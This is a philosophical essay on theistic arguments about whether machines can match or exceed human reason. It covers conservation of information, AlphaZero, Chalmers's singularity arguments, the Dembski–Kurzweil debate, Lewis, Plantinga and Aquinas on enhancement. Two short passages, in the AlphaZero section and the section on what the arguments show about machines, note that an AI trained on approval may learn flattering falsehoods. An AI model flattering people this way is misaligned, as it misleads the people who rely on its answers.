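*Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) is in effect a modern version of the causal principle. William Dembski is the critic of human-level AI discussed earlier, and Robert Marks is an electrical engineer at Baylor University. They hold that a computer search does better than chance only if someone or something has supplied information about the problem, and they measure how much.

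Suppose that one key out of 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, opens a door, and that a visitor may try only one. Her chance of success, *p*, is 1/2<sup>20</sup>. Dembski and Marks measure the difficulty of the problem as −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, which here is 20 bits. Now suppose that someone gives her a hint that raises her chance, *q*, to one half. The remaining difficulty is −log<sub>2</sub> *q*, or 1 bit. They call the difference active information:

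*I*<sub>+</sub> = log<sub>2</sub>(*q*/*p*) = log<sub>2</sub>(2<sup>20</sup>/2) = 19 bits

The hint gave her 19 bits of active information. A false hint would have had negative active information, because it would have left her worse off than picking a key at random.

This rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, published in 1997, in which David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never check the same place twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements, and a player may open two boxes. Anna always opens the left and middle boxes. Beth opens the left box, then the middle one if she found a coin and the right one if she didn't. Over the eight arrangements, each of them finds two coins twice, one coin four times and nothing twice. Adapting to what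 she finds doesn't help Beth, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

Suppose, though, that whoever fills the boxes always puts coins either in both the left and middle boxes or in the right one only. Beth then finds two coins in the first case and one in the second, whereas Anna finds two and none. Beth does better because her rule suits the way the boxes are filled. The theorems therefore don't rule out that some methods are better than others in our world, which is only one of the possible worlds and a fairly orderly one.

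Dembski and Marks acknowledge in their paper that search methods can do very well on particular kinds of problem. They add that the necessary information "does not magically materialize" but comes from the programmer, who decides how to build knowledge of the problem into the search. In *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, Dembski presented the paper as support for intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of design by an intelligent cause. A critical post, *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), pointed out that the paper does not mention intelligent design directly.

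The mathematics doesn't show where the information came from. If nobody helps the visitor but she notices that only two of the keys are worn, and one of the two is sure to be right, she gains the same 19 bits from scratches in the metal. If the programmer were always the source, a machine could never know more than its makers had told it. *Immaterial Evidence*, in the Christian magazine Salvo, makes a similar mistake when it compares search to the game in which a child looks for a hidden prize while someone calls out "warmer" or "colder". The caller is intelligent, but a person looking for a fire in a dark building can follow the heat without anyone calling out.

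Joe Felsenstein, a population geneticist, and Tom English, a computer scientist whose theorem Dembski and Marks cite, developed this reply for evolution in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015). They imagine a creature with a stretch of DNA 1,000 bases long. Changing one base can produce any of 3,000 neighbouring sequences. In each generation the creature moves to the fittest neighbour if it is fitter than the current sequence. After one step from a random sequence, the creature is about 3,001 times as likely to have the fittest sequence of all as a random guess is to find it. By Dembski and Marks's own formula, that is about 11.6 bits of active information, and it comes from some sequences being fitter than others.

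English also simulated the worst kind of case, in which each sequence's fitness is unrelated to that of its neighbours. The creature typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98 per cent of all the others. In reality, ordinary physics tends to give similar sequences similar fitness, which helps much more.

Dembski and Marks, writing with Winston Ewert, also proved that if we pick a search at random from all possible searches, the chance that it succeeds with probability *q* or more is at most *p*/*q*. For the keys, at most one search in 524,288 would do as well as the hint. So it seems that someone must have chosen a good search, and that the choice required as much information as it saved. Felsenstein and English answer that "all possible searches" includes ones that ignore fitness or are designed to move towards worse sequences. Natural processes aren't drawn at random from that collection.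 A believer can still ask why the laws of physics favour good searches, but Felsenstein and English suggest taking this up with cosmologists. The question has little to do with what engineers can build, since they use the same laws.

Machines can also get information by searching. By Dembski and Marks's measure, trying 1,024 possibilities instead of one adds about 10 bits, whoever wrote the program. The machine needs a way to recognise the right answer. A programmer who doesn't know which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but knows how to check a candidate, can write a few lines that test candidates until they find 83 and 97. AI systems that search for mathematical proofs can use a proof checker in the same way.

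Conservation of information is therefore plausible as a claim about all the causes of a machine's success taken together. A machine that does better than chance must owe its success to something, such as its programmer, its data, its checker or the regularity of the world. But the claim does not limit the machine to its programmer's ability.

### AlphaZero

The clearest historical test is AlphaZero, a program DeepMind announced in December 2017. Samuel had chosen the features his program looked for. AlphaZero's makers gave it the rules of chess but no human games to study and no advice on what makes a position good.

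The program consisted of a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers, and a procedure for looking ahead. Given a position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. Its numbers were random at first, so its estimates were worthless. The program then played against itself, using the network's estimates before each move to decide which lines to explore, with some randomness so that it would occasionally try moves it had rated poor. After the games, the training procedure adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the results of looking ahead and who had actually won. Better estimates led to better games, which gave better material for training.

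DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Stockfish was one of the strongest chess programs of the time and could already beat any human. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by the same method. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, had been a chess master at thirteen, but neither he nor his colleagues could have played at that level or told the program how to.

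A defender of the causal principle may say that the makers still supplied everything important. They did supply the rules, the learning method, enormous computing power, and the judgement that this type of network would suit board games. But the rules of chess are available to any beginner. They determine the best moves in every position, so a being with unlimited time could work them out, and AlphaZero got much further in doing so than any person had. If knowing the rules is enough for the makers to have contained AlphaZero's skill eminently, then anyone who has read the rules contains it too, and eminent containment no longer limits what a maker can make.

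The defender could instead say that playing chess well is not a real perfection because the program understands nothing. This position is consistent, but it abandons the performance claim for chess. The causal principle would also no longer apply to any task that a machine could do without understanding, however important the task.

Wiener had already seen a more serious limit. He wrote that a game-playing machine can learn any task that has a clear and objective test of success. He contrasted chess with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, in which the hoops wander off and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so nobody could learn to win. Many of the things people use reason for have no agreed test, such as deciding wisely whether to forgive a brother or close a hospital. If a machine's only measure of success is its makers' approval, it may learn only to please them.

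Even then, the limit would depend on what the makers can recognise, not on what they can do. Plenty of readers can tell a great novel from a mediocre one without being able to write either. A machine trained on such judgements could do better than the judges, up to the point where they could no longer tell a better answer from a worse one. The believer would need to show that wisdom lies beyond that point, and the principle that a cause must contain its effect does not help to show this.

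## The case from evolution and the brain, and religious replies

Naturalists cite evolution as a counterexample to the principle that a cause cannot produce anything greater than itself. On their account, single-celled organisms without minds evolved over several billion years into people who can do algebra. They argue that if a process without intelligence could do that, intelligent engineers should be able to do it too, and faster.

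The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set this out as a short argument:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce artificial intelligence of at least that level before long.
3. So, unless something stops them, they will.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and the things that might stop people include a war or a decision not to try. He knew that some readers would deny the first premise because they think God intervened, so he reworded both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise more plausible, since engineers would have no miracle to reproduce, and leaves most of the religious disagreement about the first.

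A believer who holds that God gives each person a rational soul denies the reworded first premise. She says that evolution may have produced the human body but did not produce reason.

### Evolved bodies and created souls

Many believers who say this accept nearly everything biologists teach about human origins. Pius XII allowed Catholics to consider the body's evolution while insisting that God creates souls, and in 1996 John Paul II called evolution more than a hypothesis. The Christian philosopher Richard Swinburne, in *The Evolution of the Soul* (1986), held that human beings evolved, that animals also have souls, and that God gives a soul to each human embryo able to receive one. He argued that natural selection can explain why creatures with certain experiences survived, but not why events in a brain produce any experience at all. Fossils and genetic comparisons can't settle a dispute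 between Swinburne and a naturalist, because both expect the same findings.

On this view, evolution prepared the human body, as Aquinas thought parents prepare a child's. The evolutionary argument then shows at most that engineers might make something fit to receive a soul. Turing and Cutter raised the question of whether it would receive one.

But if God gives rational souls only to human beings, and human beings evolved gradually, then the first people with reason had parents without it, and their brains can't have differed much from their parents'. If these children spoke, planned and solved problems only a little better than their parents, then evolution had already produced nearly all the abilities by which we recognise reason, and the soul added understanding but not much performance. Chalmers's argument would then still support the conclusion that engineers can match human performance.

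If the children instead far outperformed their parents, archaeologists might hope to find a sudden change. But the stone tools they have found go back about three million years and improve slowly. Ornaments and burials, some of them made by Neanderthals, appear at different times in different places. This is only weak evidence against a sudden gift of reason, because a few very clever people with no schools or writing might have left little behind.

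Some Christians can explain human reason without a separate gift from God. William Hasker, an American philosopher, thinks that the brain itself produces the mind when its parts are organised in the right way. A theist who agrees with him can accept even the reworded version of Chalmers's first premise and still hold that God gave us reason, by making a world in which matter can produce it.

### How lucky evolution was

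The second premise also has critics who don't believe in miracles. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. Even if it evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, people on such a planet would see that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded almost everywhere. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce reason, but not that this was easy.

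Shulman and Bostrom look for better evidence in the history of life, including abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses, for example, solve problems well, although our last common ancestor with them was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. The two conclude that such evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence might have been extremely hard to evolve, and so should make us somewhat more confident that engineers can build it.

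They also estimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution inside a computer. Simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second, whereas the fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could skip much of this computation, because much of natural selection acts on things like immune systems, but nobody could say how much they could skip.

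A believer may welcome the idea that reason was a one in 10<sup>1000</sup> accident, since that looks much like a miracle. But such odds would do little to limit engineers, because how hard something is to reach by blind trial may tell us very little about how hard it is to design. Evolution never gave any animal wheels to roll on, for example, yet a carpenter can make a pair in a day.

### Copying the brain

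The other argument that Chalmers gives doesn't depend on how people came to reason:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence.
4. So, unless something stops us, there will be artificial intelligence.

Here, a machine is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers reasons that if physical laws govern the brain's smallest parts, a computer can in principle simulate those parts as closely as we like.

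Someone might object that the copy would lack understanding. Chalmers thinks it would have understanding if it had the same internal organisation, but he sets the question aside here by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. A copy of a mathematician would write the proofs she would have written, whether or not it understood them. The emulation argument is therefore against the performance claim, and someone who accepts it can still hold the possession claim.

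An exact copy of a brain would match human reason but not surpass it. Chalmers compares emulation to having children, the usual way of making human-level intelligence. A more accurate copy of a brain would not be cleverer than the brain, just as parents who get better at sex do not have cleverer babies as a result. But engineers could run copies on faster hardware, set many of them to work together, or alter them. He also expects that other methods, such as machine learning, would be easy to improve once they reached human level. A system slightly better than people at designing AI could then design one better still, and so on.

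He admits that the gains might shrink. If the first system were 10 per cent better than its makers, the next 5 per cent better than the first, the next 2.5 per cent better again, and so on, then no system in the series would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the people who started it. Theology doesn't help decide whether the gains would shrink like this, and a naturalist who expects them to can doubt superintelligence without appealing to souls.

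One way for a believer to resist the emulation argument is to deny that the brain is a machine. She may hold that the soul acts on the brain, so that some neurons fire when physical causes alone would not have made them fire. Chalmers calls this perhaps the most important remaining form of resistance, and allows that human-level AI may be impossible if something nonphysical affects the brain and engineers can neither copy nor create it. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but sees little evidence for the strong form this reply needs. He also thinks that even if consciousness does influence behaviour, engineers could probably emulate its influence. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

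The believer may instead follow Aquinas and say that the brain obeys physical laws like any other organ, but that understanding isn't something the brain does. She then has to explain how understanding affects what people say. When a mathematician grasps a proof and writes it down, her hand moves because neurons fire. If physical laws alone determine how they fire, an accurate copy of her nervous system would write the same proof, and the believer has to give up the performance claim. If they fire partly because the mathematician understands the proof, physical laws don't fully govern the brain, and neuroscientists could in principle find where those laws fail. Hylomorphists usually answer that the soul is the form of the body and doesn't push neurons about from outside, but this leaves open whether physics alone would predict how the neurons fire.

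Neuroscientists have found no such failure. But they have never traced every cause between someone hearing a hard question and giving a reasoned answer, so they have not looked very closely where a believer would expect to find it.

### How much thought depends on the brain

Naturalists also appeal to medicine. A stroke in one part of the brain can take away speech, anaesthetics stop thought, and dementia removes first a person's memories and later her judgement. Believers have long replied that the soul uses the brain as a pianist uses a piano, so damage to the brain can impair thought without harming the soul. Aquinas similarly held that the intellect has no organ of its own but works on images that bodily organs supply.

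This reply explains lost abilities well. It is less good at explaining why some injuries to the front of the brain make a prudent man reckless while leaving his speech and memory nearly intact, since breaking a piano doesn't change the pianist's taste in music. A believer can answer that judgement also depends on feelings and images that the brain supplies. But if she attributes more of reason to the brain, engineers might be able to copy more of it.

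Some believers think the medical evidence favours them. In *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999), published in the American religious magazine First Things, William Dembski described a student whom the neurologist John Lorber had examined at Sheffield. The student had an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics, but fluid filled most of his skull, and a scan showed a layer of brain tissue about a millimetre thick where most people have 4.5 centimetres. Dembski considered the case an embarrassment to anyone who thinks a person is only nerves.

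The case is remarkable, but slow fluid pressure compresses brain tissue as well as destroying it, so a thin layer may contain many more neurons than its thickness suggests. Many other people with similar scans have severe disabilities, which is hard to explain if reasoning needs little brain tissue.

### Kurzweil and Dembski

Dembski's essay attacked Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his work on speech recognition. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil had predicted that within about thirty years people would scan their brains and live on as computer programs, far surpassing anyone who declined. A 2002 book reprinted a shorter version of the essay with Kurzweil's reply, and Kurzweil returned to the dispute in a section of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) called "The Criticism from Theism".

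Dembski's essay defines a machine as a system of physical parts characterised entirely by their motions and changes. It argues that a machine could never become aware of God, because once God acted on it, something beyond its parts would have affected it and it would no longer be a machine. Kurzweil called this a tautology, and he was right that the conclusion follows only from the definition, under which even a clock would stop being a machine if God moved its hands.

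Kurzweil also complained that Dembski's idea of a machine came from nineteenth-century clockwork. He expected machines as complex as a brain to be just as unpredictable, and said that Dembski assumed the limits of present machines were permanent.

Dembski, in *The Primacy of the First Person*, his answer of 2002, rebuilt Kurzweil's case in seven steps:

1. Overwhelming evidence shows that a purely material evolution gave rise to human beings and their consciousness.
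2. Competition drove it, through random genetic change and natural selection.
3. Programmers can imitate this process in evolutionary computation, which varies candidate solutions and keeps the best.
4. We can measure the brain's complexity, and computers will soon exceed it.
5. Those computers, with suitable programs, will therefore exceed human cognitive capacities.
6. A suitable program is one that gives the computer the right patterns.
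7. Evolutionary computation, neural networks and similar methods will supply those patterns, and with them consciousness.

His objection to the first step was that nobody has explained the origin of life or of animals by material causes. He disputed the second by quoting two biologists who had written that there were no detailed Darwinian accounts of how any biochemical system evolved. Both objections come from intelligent design, and most Christians who accept evolution would not make them. The lack of a material explanation so far is also poor evidence that none exists.

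Dembski objected to the third step, arguing that evolutionary computation works only when someone intelligent chooses a good measure of success and fits the method to the problem. This anticipates the argument about conservation of information that he later published with Marks. Even if he is right, the objection counts only against unguided evolution, because engineers are intelligent and can supply the measure of success.

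His objection to the fourth step was stronger. He asked whether counting neurons and connections is the right way to measure a brain, since each connection uses a variety of chemicals and the brain doesn't keep time with a single clock as most computers do. In a July 2002 online discussion, transcribed in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), Kurzweil argued that the brain is simpler than it looks. He estimated that the human genome's roughly six billion bits would compress to about 24 million bytes, only about half of which concern the brain. The rest of the brain's complexity, he said, comes from partly random growth and from learning. If he is right, engineers may need to copy only a fairly short set of instructions and then let the machine learn. But a genome builds a brain only inside a living cell that can read it, so his figure leaves out part of what engineers would have to reproduce.

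Dembski answered the last three steps together. He argued that even if every state of a brain corresponds to a state of some computer, the computer would not for that reason have the brain's capacities, just as a list that matches spoken words with written ones doesn't explain how people communicate. He compared Mozart with his contemporary Muzio Clementi. Either could in principle have written down any piece the other wrote, but Mozart was much the better composer.

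This would be a good reply if Chalmers's emulation matched only the brain's states, but it also copies how each state leads to the next. Mozart and Clementi differed in that respect, so the same theme and commission would have led them to write different music. A machine that went from state to state as Mozart's brain did would write what Mozart would have written, unless something other than his brain was composing.

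Kurzweil holds that a mind is a pattern and that it doesn't matter what material carries it. Dembski objected that a pattern means nothing until someone interprets it, and that if the interpreter is only another pattern, no person is left to do the interpreting. He suggested that the brain thinks only in the sense that a book informs, which requires a mind to read it. Kurzweil had joked that if Dembski's "intelligence-enhancing extra-material stuff" existed, he would like to know where to get some. Dembski replied that Kurzweil already had it, because it was the "I" that wanted some.

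Comparing a brain to a book is odd, because a book doesn't change between readings, whereas a brain changes constantly and moves its body. Dembski also doesn't explain how a mind reads anything, since he takes the first person to be basic. That is fair, as every theory takes something to be basic, but it gives a naturalist no reason to agree.

Kurzweil also left a gap when Dembski asked him, in the online discussion, what in a computation could ground a first-person point of view. He answered that human beings have a coherent, though imperfect, organisation and are more than a loose association of processes. This describes how a brain is organised but does not explain why it has a first-person point of view. In his 2005 book he conceded, in agreement with Dembski, that no objective observation can settle whether a machine is conscious. His forecast that machines will surpass human abilities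 does not depend on answering Dembski's question, so the question does not refute it.

Dembski and Chalmers don't fit neatly on either side of the dispute about souls. In his 1999 essay, Dembski rejects materialism, but he also rejects substance dualism because he thinks a soul could not act on matter wholly governed by physical laws. He instead denies that physical laws are absolute, so he rejects Chalmers's premise that the brain is a machine without holding that God inserts a separate soul into it.

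In a later interview, Evangelicals Now's *Creation questions* (2003), Dembski cut the seven-step reconstruction to four steps: people are wholly material, their brains have a certain complexity, computers are fast exceeding it, and so computers will soon beat human minds. He blamed the conclusion on "materialistic presuppositions". This version leaves out evolution, and Kurzweil's case loses little without it, because an engineer who wants to copy a brain needs to know how it works, whatever its history. In 2021, in another article titled *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Dembski recommended his original essay again and said its arguments remained current.

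### Lewis's argument from reason

Other believers have asked why a naturalist should trust the reasoning that led him to naturalism. C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, made this argument in *Miracles* (1947). He said that we stop taking a belief seriously once we learn that it comes entirely from irrational causes. If a man thinks his house is haunted only because he is drunk, we ignore him. But if naturalism is true, Lewis argued, every belief comes entirely from irrational causes, because it comes from movements of matter. A naturalist should therefore disregard all beliefs, including his belief in naturalism.

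Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, criticised the argument at a meeting of the Oxford Socratic Club in February 1948. She distinguished irrational causes from non-rational ones. Drunkenness is an irrational cause, and we distrust it because we know from experience that it tends to produce false beliefs. The firing of neurons is non-rational, and experience gives us no such reason to distrust it. She also argued that an explanation of how someone came to say something need not compete with her reasons for saying it. A physiologist may explain why a student's hand wrote the last line of a proof, and the earlier lines may still justify it.

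Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition in response to this criticism. He distinguished two senses of "because". "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster yesterday" gives a cause of the illness. "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet" gives evidence of it. According to Lewis, a person knows the conclusion of an argument only if she believes it because she sees that it follows. If earlier physical events were enough to make her believe it, he argued, her seeing that it follows made no difference. He didn't think natural selection could turn useful responses into knowledge. An eye responds to light much more usefully than a worm's light-sensitive spot, but in his view no improvement of this kind brings it closer to knowing what light is.

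Anscombe thought that the new version did more justice to the difficulty of the subject, but added that nobody had yet explained how the grounds for a belief are connected with a person's coming to hold it. A naturalist may suggest that seeing that a conclusion follows is a physical event. An engineer, for example, can wire a circuit to give a certain output only when two inputs logically require it. The output has a physical cause, but it also depends on logic, because the engineer wired the circuit to match the logic. A believer will answer that the circuit sees nothing and that its inputs mean something only to the engineer, which takes the dispute back to Ross's argument about meaning.

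### Plantinga's argument about reliability

Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher and a Calvinist, has a different objection. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he asks how likely it is that our minds are reliable, meaning that most of our beliefs are true, if naturalism is true and we evolved. He writes this as P(R/N&E), where R is reliability, N is naturalism and E is evolution. He isn't attacking evolution, since a God who directed the process could have made sure it produced creatures capable of knowledge.

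His reason for doubt is that natural selection rewards behaviour and has no direct effect on belief. A frog that flicks its tongue at the right moment survives, whatever it believes about flies. Plantinga then imagines creatures like us on another planet and lists four ways in which their beliefs might be related to their behaviour:

1. Their beliefs have no effect on their behaviour.
2. Their beliefs affect their behaviour, but only through the physical properties of the brain states involved, and what the beliefs are about makes no difference.
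3. What they believe affects their behaviour, but makes them less likely to survive.
4. What they believe affects their behaviour and helps them to survive.

In the first two cases, selection can't favour true beliefs over false ones, because the difference doesn't affect behaviour. In the third, the creatures would be better off without beliefs. Common sense favours the fourth, but Plantinga argues that even there the beliefs could easily be false. He describes Paul, a prehistoric man who runs away from a tiger. Paul might run because he thinks it will eat him. Or he might think the tiger is a friendly pussycat, want to pet it, and believe that the best way to do so is to run away. Either set of beliefs and desires would save his life.

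Suppose a reader finds the four cases equally likely, and gives the creatures a 10 per cent chance of having reliable minds in each of the first three and a 70 per cent chance in the fourth. The overall chance is then 25 per cent. Plantinga also allows that the probability may be inscrutable, meaning that we can't tell what it is. In *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, Merricks (2002) sets out the rest of the argument, in which a low or inscrutable probability gives the naturalist a reason to doubt his own mind, and so everything he believes, including naturalism. He can't remove this doubt by testing his mind, because he would have to use his mind to do it. Someone who believes he has swallowed a drug that ruins most people's judgement is in the same position, since the drug may have ruined his judgement of whether it worked.

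The philosophers Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that Plantinga ignores which traits were available for selection to work on. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them because no zebra ever had a machine gun, not because running works better. Similarly, selection could have favoured elaborate false beliefs like Paul's over the simple belief that tigers are dangerous only if some of our ancestors held them, and nobody has shown that any did. Fitelson and Sober also correct Plantinga on his first case, in which beliefs don't cause behaviour. The same brain events might still cause both, as a single gene causes both anaemia and resistance to malaria. Beliefs and behaviour could then be reliably correlated, though nobody can say in advance how likely that is.

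They add that human minds are more reliable about some things than others. People judge distances well, but psychologists have found that they make systematic mistakes about probability. An evolutionary naturalist can expect this, because misjudging distances killed our ancestors far more often than misjudging probabilities did. It is less clear why God would have given these particular biases to beings he made in his image as knowers. This seems to me their best point, because it compares how well the two explanations fit what our minds are like.

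Plantinga also offered a preliminary argument that evolutionary naturalism is probably false, given that our minds are reliable. Fitelson and Sober found that his figures contradicted each other. He treated naturalism and traditional theism as the only serious options and as comparable in probability, say one half each, and he thought it nearly certain that our minds are reliable. But if reliability has a 10 per cent chance under naturalism and is certain under theism, its overall probability is only 0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5, or 55 per cent. Replying in *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) admitted an error in the preliminary argument but said it did not affect the main one.

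They make another point that does bear on the main argument. Someone who draws the seven of diamonds had only a 1 in 52 chance of doing so, but she shouldn't conclude that the pack was rigged if she has good evidence that it was normal. Likewise, naturalists can accept that reliable minds were improbable if they have enough other evidence that such minds evolved. Plantinga can answer that a naturalist who doubts his mind has no right to rely on that evidence, any more than the man who took the drug has. Whether this answer succeeds depends on how strong the initial doubt is. A low probability that unguided evolution would produce reliable minds seems a much weaker reason for self-doubt than having swallowed a drug known to damage the mind.

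Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, replies that belief and behaviour may be more closely connected than Plantinga's cases suggest, because there may be conceptual links between a belief's content and how it disposes someone to act. For example, part of what makes a brain state the belief that there is water to the south may be that it tends to send a thirsty person south. If so, a creature whose beliefs regularly sent it the right way would tend to have true ones. Natural selection could then favour true beliefs even if their content never causes anything. Plantinga could still doubt beliefs far removed from survival, such as those of physicists and philosophers, including naturalism.

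### What this would show about machines

Even if Plantinga's argument is sound, it doesn't show that matter can't reason. God could still have guided evolution so that purely physical brains came to hold mostly true beliefs. Engineers might then copy such a brain, and Chalmers's emulation argument would be unaffected. A believer who wants to argue that machines are limited needs Plantinga's separate arguments that people are immaterial.

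His doubt about evolved minds also doesn't carry over easily to AI systems. Developers don't have to rely on survival to produce true answers, because they can train a system on problems whose answers they know, correct its mistakes, and then test it on new problems. A wrong answer would count against the system even if the mistake were useful.

A similar doubt arises when an AI system learns only to please people, because flattering falsehoods may then serve it as well as Paul's false beliefs served him. But developers can also check the system's answers against facts and experiments, whereas natural selection could not check Paul's beliefs about the tiger this way.

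Plantinga could object that the people who check the machine have evolved minds, so a naturalist who doubts his own mind should doubt the machine too. But a theist thinks that God gave people reliable minds, and so has good reason to trust their checks. If Plantinga is right, believers should be more confident than naturalists that engineers can build a reliable machine.

Lewis's argument would count against machines more directly. If he was right, a machine wholly determined by physical causes never accepts a conclusion because it sees that the conclusion follows, so it never reasons, even if all its answers are correct. This supports the possession claim but not the performance claim, because Lewis's comparison with the eye allows a response to become ever more useful without becoming knowledge.

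## Whether human reason can be raised by technology or only by God

Even if no machine ever reasons, people might use technology to reason better. The enhancement claim is that they cannot, and believers who hold it often say that only God can raise the human mind above its natural level. Aquinas described in detail how God does so. He also thought that people with better bodies understand things better, which seems to imply that technology could improve understanding by improving the body.

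### Grace and the light of glory

In *How God is known by us*, question 12 in the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks whether a created mind can see what God is. Seeing here means understanding God directly, since God has no body. Aquinas believes the blessed in heaven see God in this way. People naturally want to know the causes of what they observe, and he argues that this desire would be futile if no created mind could ever know the first cause of everything.

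Aquinas argues that no creature can know God's essence unaided, because a mind knows things in the way that suits its own nature. The human soul is the form of a body, so people naturally come to know the natures of bodily things, such as stones, through their senses. Angels have no bodies and naturally know immaterial things as well. But every creature, including an angel, receives its existence, whereas God exists by his own nature, so only God can naturally know God's essence. Aquinas compares a created mind to a bat, which can't see the sun because the sun is too bright.

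God therefore has to strengthen the mind. Aquinas calls this strengthening the light of glory and describes it as an "increase of the intellectual powers". It makes the blessed able to see God, somewhat as a habit makes a person better able to act. They don't look at the light itself or see God reflected in it. Aquinas argues that a creature could have this light by nature only if it had God's own nature, which is impossible. A surgeon or geneticist can at most change what a creature is by nature, so neither could supply the light.

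God also strengthens minds before death, though less completely. On Aquinas's account, people get natural knowledge from sense images and a natural light that lets them draw concepts from those images. By grace, God can make the light stronger, and he sometimes forms the images himself, as in a prophet's vision. Believers can then know things they would never discover by reason, such as that God is three and one, but they still don't know what God is.

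Aquinas thinks that some of the blessed see God better than others, because those who love God more receive more of the light. Natural talent makes no difference, so an illiterate woman who loved God greatly would see more than a brilliant theologian who loved him less.

These arguments count against the hope of reaching heaven through technology. A drug that doubled a physicist's understanding of physics would bring her no closer to seeing God. But that doesn't show that such a drug is impossible, which it would have to be if technology could not raise human reason.

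A defender of the objection might point out that Aquinas calls even natural reason a share in the divine light. *Participatio Divini Luminis* discusses interpreters who stress this and hold that natural reason shares in that light in the same way as the powers that grace and glory add. Perhaps, then, any increase in reason is an increase in God's light, which only God can give. But Aquinas thinks that God gives natural reason its light through the ordinary course of things, in which bodies matter a great deal.

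Grace also requires a power that can be raised. Aquinas holds that not even God can raise eyesight to see him, because sight is wholly material. God can raise the intellect further because it can already consider a thing's nature apart from its matter. If machines have no intellect, grace could not raise them any more than it could raise the eye, as long as they remained machines.

### What a better body does

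Aquinas returns to differences between minds in *Part 1, Question 85* of the same work. He says we know from experience that some people understand more deeply than others. For example, someone who can trace a conclusion back to first principles understands it better than someone who knows only its immediate cause. He gives two explanations for these differences, both involving the body.

According to Aquinas, one reason some people understand better than others is that they have a greater power of understanding to begin with. He argues that matter receives a form according to its capacity, so "the better the disposition of a body, the better the soul allotted to it" (*Whether one person can understand one and the same thing better*, in an older English translation). As evidence, he quotes Aristotle's remark that people with soft flesh are mentally gifted. Nobody believes that now, but a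 modern follower could replace soft flesh with well-connected neurons and keep the rest of the argument.

Aquinas's other explanation is that the intellect relies on lower powers, which do have bodily organs. These include imagination, memory and what he calls the cogitative power, by which people judge particular things and situations. A person whose lower powers work well is better prepared to understand.

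A drug given to an adult would presumably act on the lower powers. Suppose a student can keep only four steps of a proof in mind at once and loses the thread of longer ones. If a pill let her keep eight in mind, she would understand proofs she couldn't follow before. Aquinas could say that her intellect was unchanged and had better material to work on, much as the defender of the enhancement claim says about coffee. But on this reading we can't infer from the claim how much she could come to understand, since nobody knows how far an unchanged human intellect could go with a much better memory.

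Gene editing is harder for the defender to explain away. If scientists edited an early embryo's genes so that it grew a better brain, then by Aquinas's reasoning God would give it a soul with a greater power of understanding. Technology would then have helped raise the power itself, even though the power still came from God.

Someone could object that Aquinas was describing how people naturally vary, and that God needn't give a better soul to match a body that scientists have altered. But the principle about matter and its capacity sets no condition on how the matter came to have that capacity. And given what Aquinas said about children conceived in adultery, God wouldn't withhold a soul merely because he disapproved of what the scientists did.

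Some medieval scholars disliked the idea that human souls are unequal. But in 1277 the Bishop of Paris condemned the opinion that no intellect can be nobler than another, on the grounds that Christ's soul would then be no nobler than Judas's.

Aquinas says that bodily differences make people different individuals, not different species. So however able a gene-edited woman became, she would still learn through her senses and reason step by step. If raising reason "above its natural level" means going beyond this human way of knowing, Aquinas agrees that no technology could do it. If it means going beyond what any human being has yet achieved, he gives no reason to think it impossible.

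An implant raises the further question of whether it would become part of the body. If the living brain incorporated the device, the device would improve one of the lower powers. If it remained a foreign object, it would be more like a notebook that its owner never had to take out of her pocket. Either way, she could answer questions that she couldn't answer before.

Researchers don't separate the intellect from the lower powers as Aquinas does. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, a 2019 review, defines cognitive enhancement as improving the ways we acquire knowledge and understand the world, and lists attention and memory alongside judgement and reasoning. Aquinas would assign memory to a bodily organ and reasoning to the intellect. If a treatment raised scores on a reasoning test, he could always attribute the gain to better memory or imagination, and it's hard to think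 of an experiment that would prove him wrong.

The practical obstacles may be more serious than the theological ones. An article from the Henry Center, an evangelical institute near Chicago, notes that thousands of genetic elements affect intelligence but together explain only a fraction of the differences between people, and that drugs always involve trade-offs. These are reasons to expect slow progress, and they don't depend on religious belief.

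### Angels

Aquinas ranked human reason as the lowest kind of created mind, below every angel. People have to reason step by step, but an angel that knows what something is knows at once everything about it that a person could reach by reasoning. A student who has learned what a triangle is still has to prove that its angles add up to two right angles, whereas an angel would not need the proof.

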